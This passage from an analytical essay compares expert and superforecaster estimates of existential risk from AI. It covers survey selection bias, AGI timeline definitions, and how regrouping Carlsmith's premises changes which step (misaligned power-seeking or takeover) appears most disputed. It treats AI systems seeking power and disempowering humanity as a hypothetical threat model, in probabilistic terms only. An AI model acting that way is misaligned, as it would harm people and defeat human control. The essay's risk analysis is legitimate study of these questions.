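Field also found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. A single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about them, as Bates pointed out about his own self-described experts.

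In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This seems to conflict with Field's result, but both findings could be true. Someone may have thought about the social impacts of AI without meeting the technical concepts that Field asked about. Also, because so many people answer 5% or 10%, the group that had thought little about these impacts could have had fewer very high answers without its median changing.

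If unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement, some low estimates may not reflect a rejected premise. A person who has never heard the argument that capable planners tend to seek power hasn't rejected it, but in a table of probabilities their 1% looks the same as considered scepticism like Thorstad's.

Inferring people's views on each premise from their overall risk estimates takes a lot of guesswork. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four components and looks for values that fit the totals given by well-known experts, but it describes these values as rough guesses only vaguely linked to what those experts have said.

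Interviews avoid this problem because the interviewer can ask people where they stop accepting an argument and why. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and had them explain their views on AI risk. Interviews are better than questionnaires for distinguishing someone who thinks alignment will be easy from someone who thinks armies would defeat a misaligned system, but they don't produce probabilities that we can compare across premises.

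### Who answers, and how much it matters

People who worry about AI may be more likely to complete a survey about it. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and by not mentioning risk in the invitation, which in 2023 gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question that year reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. The response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for a similar 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but it fell to 10% in the next AI Impacts survey.

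The best evidence that the median is sound is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part because AI risk worried them. The upper end of the distribution is more vulnerable to selection bias. If researchers who would give at least 25% were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among those contacted would be 15% instead of 26%. If the same were true of those who would give at least 10%, their share would fall from 51% to 34%, and the median would drop below 10%.

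AI safety specialists alone could hardly cause such a large distortion. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the share was similar in 2024, all of these people gave at least 25%, and they were twice as likely to respond as anyone else, correcting for their higher response rate would lower the 26% only to about 22%.

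Demographic differences also affect the spread. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate in 2023 and generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so the survey probably makes opinion look more divided than it is, though only slightly, because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

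Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. It's unclear which way this biases the results. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave 9% in his review of Carlsmith's report, says at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. But both were speaking in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found participants through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of people from safety teams.

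Who chooses to take part can affect the results far more than how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The event took place more than two years later and the wording was slightly different, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes the difference to who chose to come.

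Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on AI risk has a similar limitation. A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared its figures with about 15 earlier estimates and ranked them around fourth highest. The reader noted that some of the estimates in the comparison covered only one type of alignment failure, so part of the apparent disagreement came from people estimating different dangers.

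Some researchers decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the probability between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. This last group may disagree with both of the others, but a measure of the spread between probabilities can't include them.

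## Does the answer change with the target date and the grouping of premises?

Carlsmith chose a 2070 deadline and six premises, and both choices affect which premise looks most disputed. A nearer deadline makes people disagree more about timelines, and merging premises can move the largest disagreement to a different part of the argument.

### Two arrival curves

Suppose Anna thinks that each year from 2027 there is a 15% chance that somebody builds powerful AI, if nobody has already, and Ben thinks the yearly chance is 4%. If h is the yearly chance, the probability that powerful AI exists after n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

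| By the end of | Anna | Ben | Ratio | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 48% | 15% | 3.2 | 33 | 1.64 |
| 2050 | 98% | 62% | 1.6 | 36 | 3.37 |
| 2070 | 99.9% | 83% | 1.2 | 17 | 5.54 |
| 2100 | 99.999% | 95% | 1.05 | 5 | 9.06 |

Now suppose Anna gives alignment difficulty a probability of 60% and Ben gives it 30%, a ratio of 2, whatever the deadline. If we ask them about a catastrophe by 2030, their answers differ more because of timelines than because of alignment. The order reverses at about 2040, so alignment accounts for more of the difference if we ask about 2070.

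By contrast, the gap between Anna and Ben in percentage points is largest at intermediate dates, while the gap in log-odds keeps growing as the period lengthens, because Anna becomes almost certain much sooner than Ben. The growing gap in log-odds hardly affects their totals.

The ratio for timelines also has a ceiling, because nobody can give more than 100%. If the more sceptical person gives 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2. Among the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered every question, the upper quartile for alignment difficulty was 1.9 times the lower. Timelines could divide two people that much only if the more sceptical one gave that premise about 53% or less. Wallace gave it 10% even for 2070, so timelines remain important for some people even when the deadline is distant.

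The forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament follow a similar pattern. Hadshar gives each group's median probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by three dates:

| AGI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9.0 | 8 | 2.28 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 | 26 | 1.19 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 12 | 0.81 |

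Only five AI experts answered, so the 9% for 2030 is fragile. Among all the experts who answered, including specialists in other risks, the median for 2030 was 3%, which reduces the first ratio to 3. The ratio still falls steadily as the target date gets later. The log-odds gap also shrinks here, unlike Anna and Ben's, so whether it grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the two curves.

A near deadline can also increase disagreement about the later premises. A takeover by 2030 requires somebody to build the system, deploy it and lose control of it within a few years. The two groups in the tournament's follow-up gave median dates for AI displacing humans that were about four centuries apart, so they would probably disagree about disempowerment by 2030 even if they agreed on when AGI would arrive.

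### Forecasts made in 2026

Current forecasts of "AGI" differ by up to two decades, but they use different definitions of the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring a commercially available AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

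The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives dates for an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project uses "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

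The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. One criterion, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is that the system reliably passes a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it apart from a human.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
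| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030 |

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a probability of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If a typical expert holds these probabilities, nobody's estimate for 2065 can be more than 1.7 times as high, because the maximum is 100%. But someone who gives 90% by 2039 would differ from that expert by a factor of 4.5, more than most pairs of Carlsmith's reviewers differed on alignment difficulty.

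Halstead's 80% for 2035 and the panel's 20% for 2039 don't amount to a fourfold disagreement about timelines, because an AI could replace programmers years before it outperformed lawyers and doctors. Halstead's figures also come from a forecast in which, as the AI Futures Project explains, progress goes as fast as technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. Someone who expected strict regulation could agree with him about the technology and still forecast a later date.

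None of these milestones is an APS system. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model noted that Kokotajlo expects APS systems before AI that transforms the economy, and perhaps before AGI, while the researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI to come first. They added that a sceptic might expect AGI but doubt that anybody will build the agentic systems in Carlsmith's argument. That sceptic would give an early date on Metaculus and a low probability for the timelines premise.

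The tournament's closing survey shows how much definitions can matter. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it had to replace human labour cheaply or transform the world as profoundly, although the tournament's median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was about 21%. AI experts gave this stricter AGI 20%, 1.5 times the superforecasters' figure. For transformative AI, superforecasters gave 3.8% and AI experts 15%, 3.9 times as much. On a log scale, the difference over AGI is about 20% of the gap between the groups' estimates of extinction risk, and the difference over transformative AI is about 63%. These shares are close to the 18% and 50% implied by the groups' conditional forecasts.

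The panel's range of 2039 (25% probability) to 2065 (75%) seems to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all its questions to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the AGI question is typical, individual experts' median dates are also spread over decades.

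Forecasts also change quickly. On the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the median forecast was June 2033 in late October 2025. By October 2026, Metaculus showed November 2030. Two groups asked a year apart would therefore differ by about two and a half years, even if they would always agree when asked at the same time.

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do. On the 2026 panel, their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. If superforecasters are still less worried about extinction, timelines are unlikely to be the reason. However, the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so they are not directly comparable with the tournament's AI specialists.

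### Questions that assume AGI

Questions that tell people to assume AGI or HLMI has arrived leave out the timelines premise. Examples are the researcher surveys' question about the effects of HLMI and a Metaculus question on which users gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

The speed of progress can still affect the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Panel members answered once assuming that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that it would match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

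| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Suppose two people accept all of these expert medians and consider only these two scenarios, but one gives rapid progress a 60% probability and the other gives it 20%. Their risk estimates for 2100 would be 6.8% and 3.6%. Their probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of 3, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of only 1.9, because slow progress also carries some risk.

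Forecasters said the risk was higher under rapid progress because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether earlier, smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity. So even when they assumed the same speed of progress, they still disagreed about the kind of correction that affects premises 4 and 5.

Early arrival also leaves researchers less time to solve alignment. Bates later built a model in which a solution to alignment and a catastrophe each arrive at an uncertain date, and whichever comes first determines the outcome. It put the risk from out-of-control AI at 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in a version without this race. In a model like this, someone who expects AGI later also has a reason to assign a lower probability to misalignment, so part of a disagreement about dates would appear as a disagreement about alignment.

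Disagreement about timelines can matter about as much as disagreement about misalignment when the deadline is near, when the AI in question has to be very powerful, or when one person doubts that it will arrive even by a distant deadline. Timelines add little to the disagreement when both people think the AI will probably exist by the deadline, and nothing directly when the question is conditional on its existence.

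### Three steps instead of six

The MTAIR project suggested a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument because a long chain of premises is more likely to leave out alternative routes to catastrophe. The shorter version merges premises 1 and 2 into one question about when AGI will arrive, keeps alignment difficulty, and merges premises 4 to 6 into the chance of a takeover if the system is misaligned. A new survey with these three questions might get different answers, but we can regroup the existing answers by multiplying the probabilities within each group. The ratio to Carlsmith's figure is in brackets.

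| | Premises 1–2 | Premise 3 | Premises 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% | 40% | 24.7% |
| Garfinkel | 24% (2.2) | 15% (2.7) | 11.3% (2.2) |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% (2.6) | 40% (1.0) | 6.5% (3.8) |
| Superforecasters | 72% (1.4) | 58% (1.5) | 0.5% (49) |

Aschenbrenner's largest difference from Carlsmith is now on takeover rather than timelines, as it was when we merged only the last two premises. In percentage points, however, his largest difference is now on premises 1 and 2, at 32 points. The difference on takeover is only 18 points because the product of its three probabilities is small for both men.

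Measured by ratio, Garfinkel still differs most from Carlsmith on alignment. The superforecasters' difference from Carlsmith on takeover becomes very large, because takeover combines three premises and they were more optimistic than he was about all of them.

Merging three premises into one makes the combined premise look more disputed, because people can disagree about each of the three, and the ratios between their estimates multiply when one person is consistently more optimistic. Splitting alignment difficulty in two, as some workshop participants wanted, would probably have made each half look less disputed than the whole.

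### Where does misalignment end?

We can also draw the boundary after premise 4. Premises 3 and 4 then form a single step about misaligned power-seeking: whether aligned systems are hard to build, and whether deployed systems seek power and do great damage. Premises 5 and 6 cover the takeover and its consequences.

| | Premises 1–2 | Premises 3–4 | Premises 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% | 26% | 38% |
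| Garfinkel | 24% (2.2) | 7.5% (3.5) | 22.5% (1.7) |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% (2.6) | 26% (1.0) | 10% (3.8) |
| Superforecasters | 72% (1.4) | 14.5% (1.8) | 2% (19) |

The superforecasters gave premise 3 alone a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but they gave a lower one to the merged step, which also covers the damage misaligned systems would do. Whether they are more or less worried than he is about misaligned AI therefore depends on how the premises are grouped.

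The boundary between premises 3 and 4 matters because the same doubt can lower either one. Suppose two people both think AI systems will rarely seek power. One concludes that safe systems are fairly easy to build, and assigns 20% to premise 3 and 90% to premise 4. The other accepts that perfect alignment is hard but expects the imperfect systems to cause little trouble, and assigns 90% to premise 3 and 20% to premise 4. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 on each premise, but both assign 18% to the two together.

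Something similar happened among Carlsmith's reviewers. Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty 15% and high-impact failures 50%, while Anonymous 1 gave 80% and 10%. Their estimates for each premise are far apart, but multiplying each reviewer's two estimates gives similar results, 7.5% and 8%. The reviewers had different reasons for their estimates.

Such differences may come from how people read the wording, as in the MTAIR workshop. Participants took premise 3 to mean that alignment is hard enough that at least one APS system will be misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They thought this reading made the argument logically valid. But the reading is also consistent with careful developers having aligned systems while reckless competitors deploy misaligned ones. A person who expects this can give premise 3 a high probability and premise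 4 a low one, because the aligned systems could help with defence. Someone who takes premise 3 to mean that nearly every system will be misaligned would give it a lower probability, but would give a higher probability to the damage that follows.

Participants also thought that developers' ability to detect misalignment would affect what they deploy, and that this wasn't clear enough in the model. If developers can spot a misaligned system, one person may count that as making alignment easier and another as preventing failures after deployment.

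The boundary between premises 4 and 5 is also unclear. Participants discussed a system that appears aligned, receives a great deal of power from people and gains resources only by legal means, so it might never do a trillion dollars of damage. They also asked whether money spent on defence against AI should count towards the trillion. If it should, a successful defence could make premise 4 true while making premise 5 less likely.

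### What survives regrouping

We can apply the same regrouping to disagreement within each panel. The table gives the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower quartile for the nine reviewers and the 20 superforecasters who gave definite figures for all six premises.

| Panel and grouping | Timelines and incentives | Misalignment | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, premise 4 in takeover | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
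| Reviewers, premise 4 in misalignment | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Superforecasters, premise 4 in takeover | 2.6 | 1.8 | about 400 |
| Superforecasters, premise 4 in misalignment | 2.6 | 6.9 | 29 |

The reviewers disagree most about whichever step includes high-impact failures, even when Thorstad is excluded. Their answers don't show whether misalignment or takeover divides them more, because the result depends on which step includes those failures, and several reviewers found that boundary hard to interpret.

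Superforecasters disagree most about takeover in both groupings, and also when the spread is measured in log-odds. The ratio of 400 between their quartiles shouldn't be taken literally, since the lower quartile is about 0.02% and some forecasters may have misunderstood the conditional questions. In percentage points, takeover has the smallest spread when premise 4 is grouped with it. The quartiles are then 7 points apart on takeover, compared with 31 on alignment difficulty and 45 on timelines and incentives, because the product of the takeover probabilities is small for nearly everyone.

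The comparison between the superforecasters' aggregate and Carlsmith is the most robust. They differ most on takeover in both groupings, whether we measure the difference in ratios, percentage points or log-odds. In Bates's survey, the experts' average for takeover is also about 1.4 times the full sample's, whichever group includes premise 4, while the ratio for misalignment is never above 1.05.

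Garfinkel's disagreement with Carlsmith also survives when measured by ratio, with misalignment first in every version. Aschenbrenner's doesn't.
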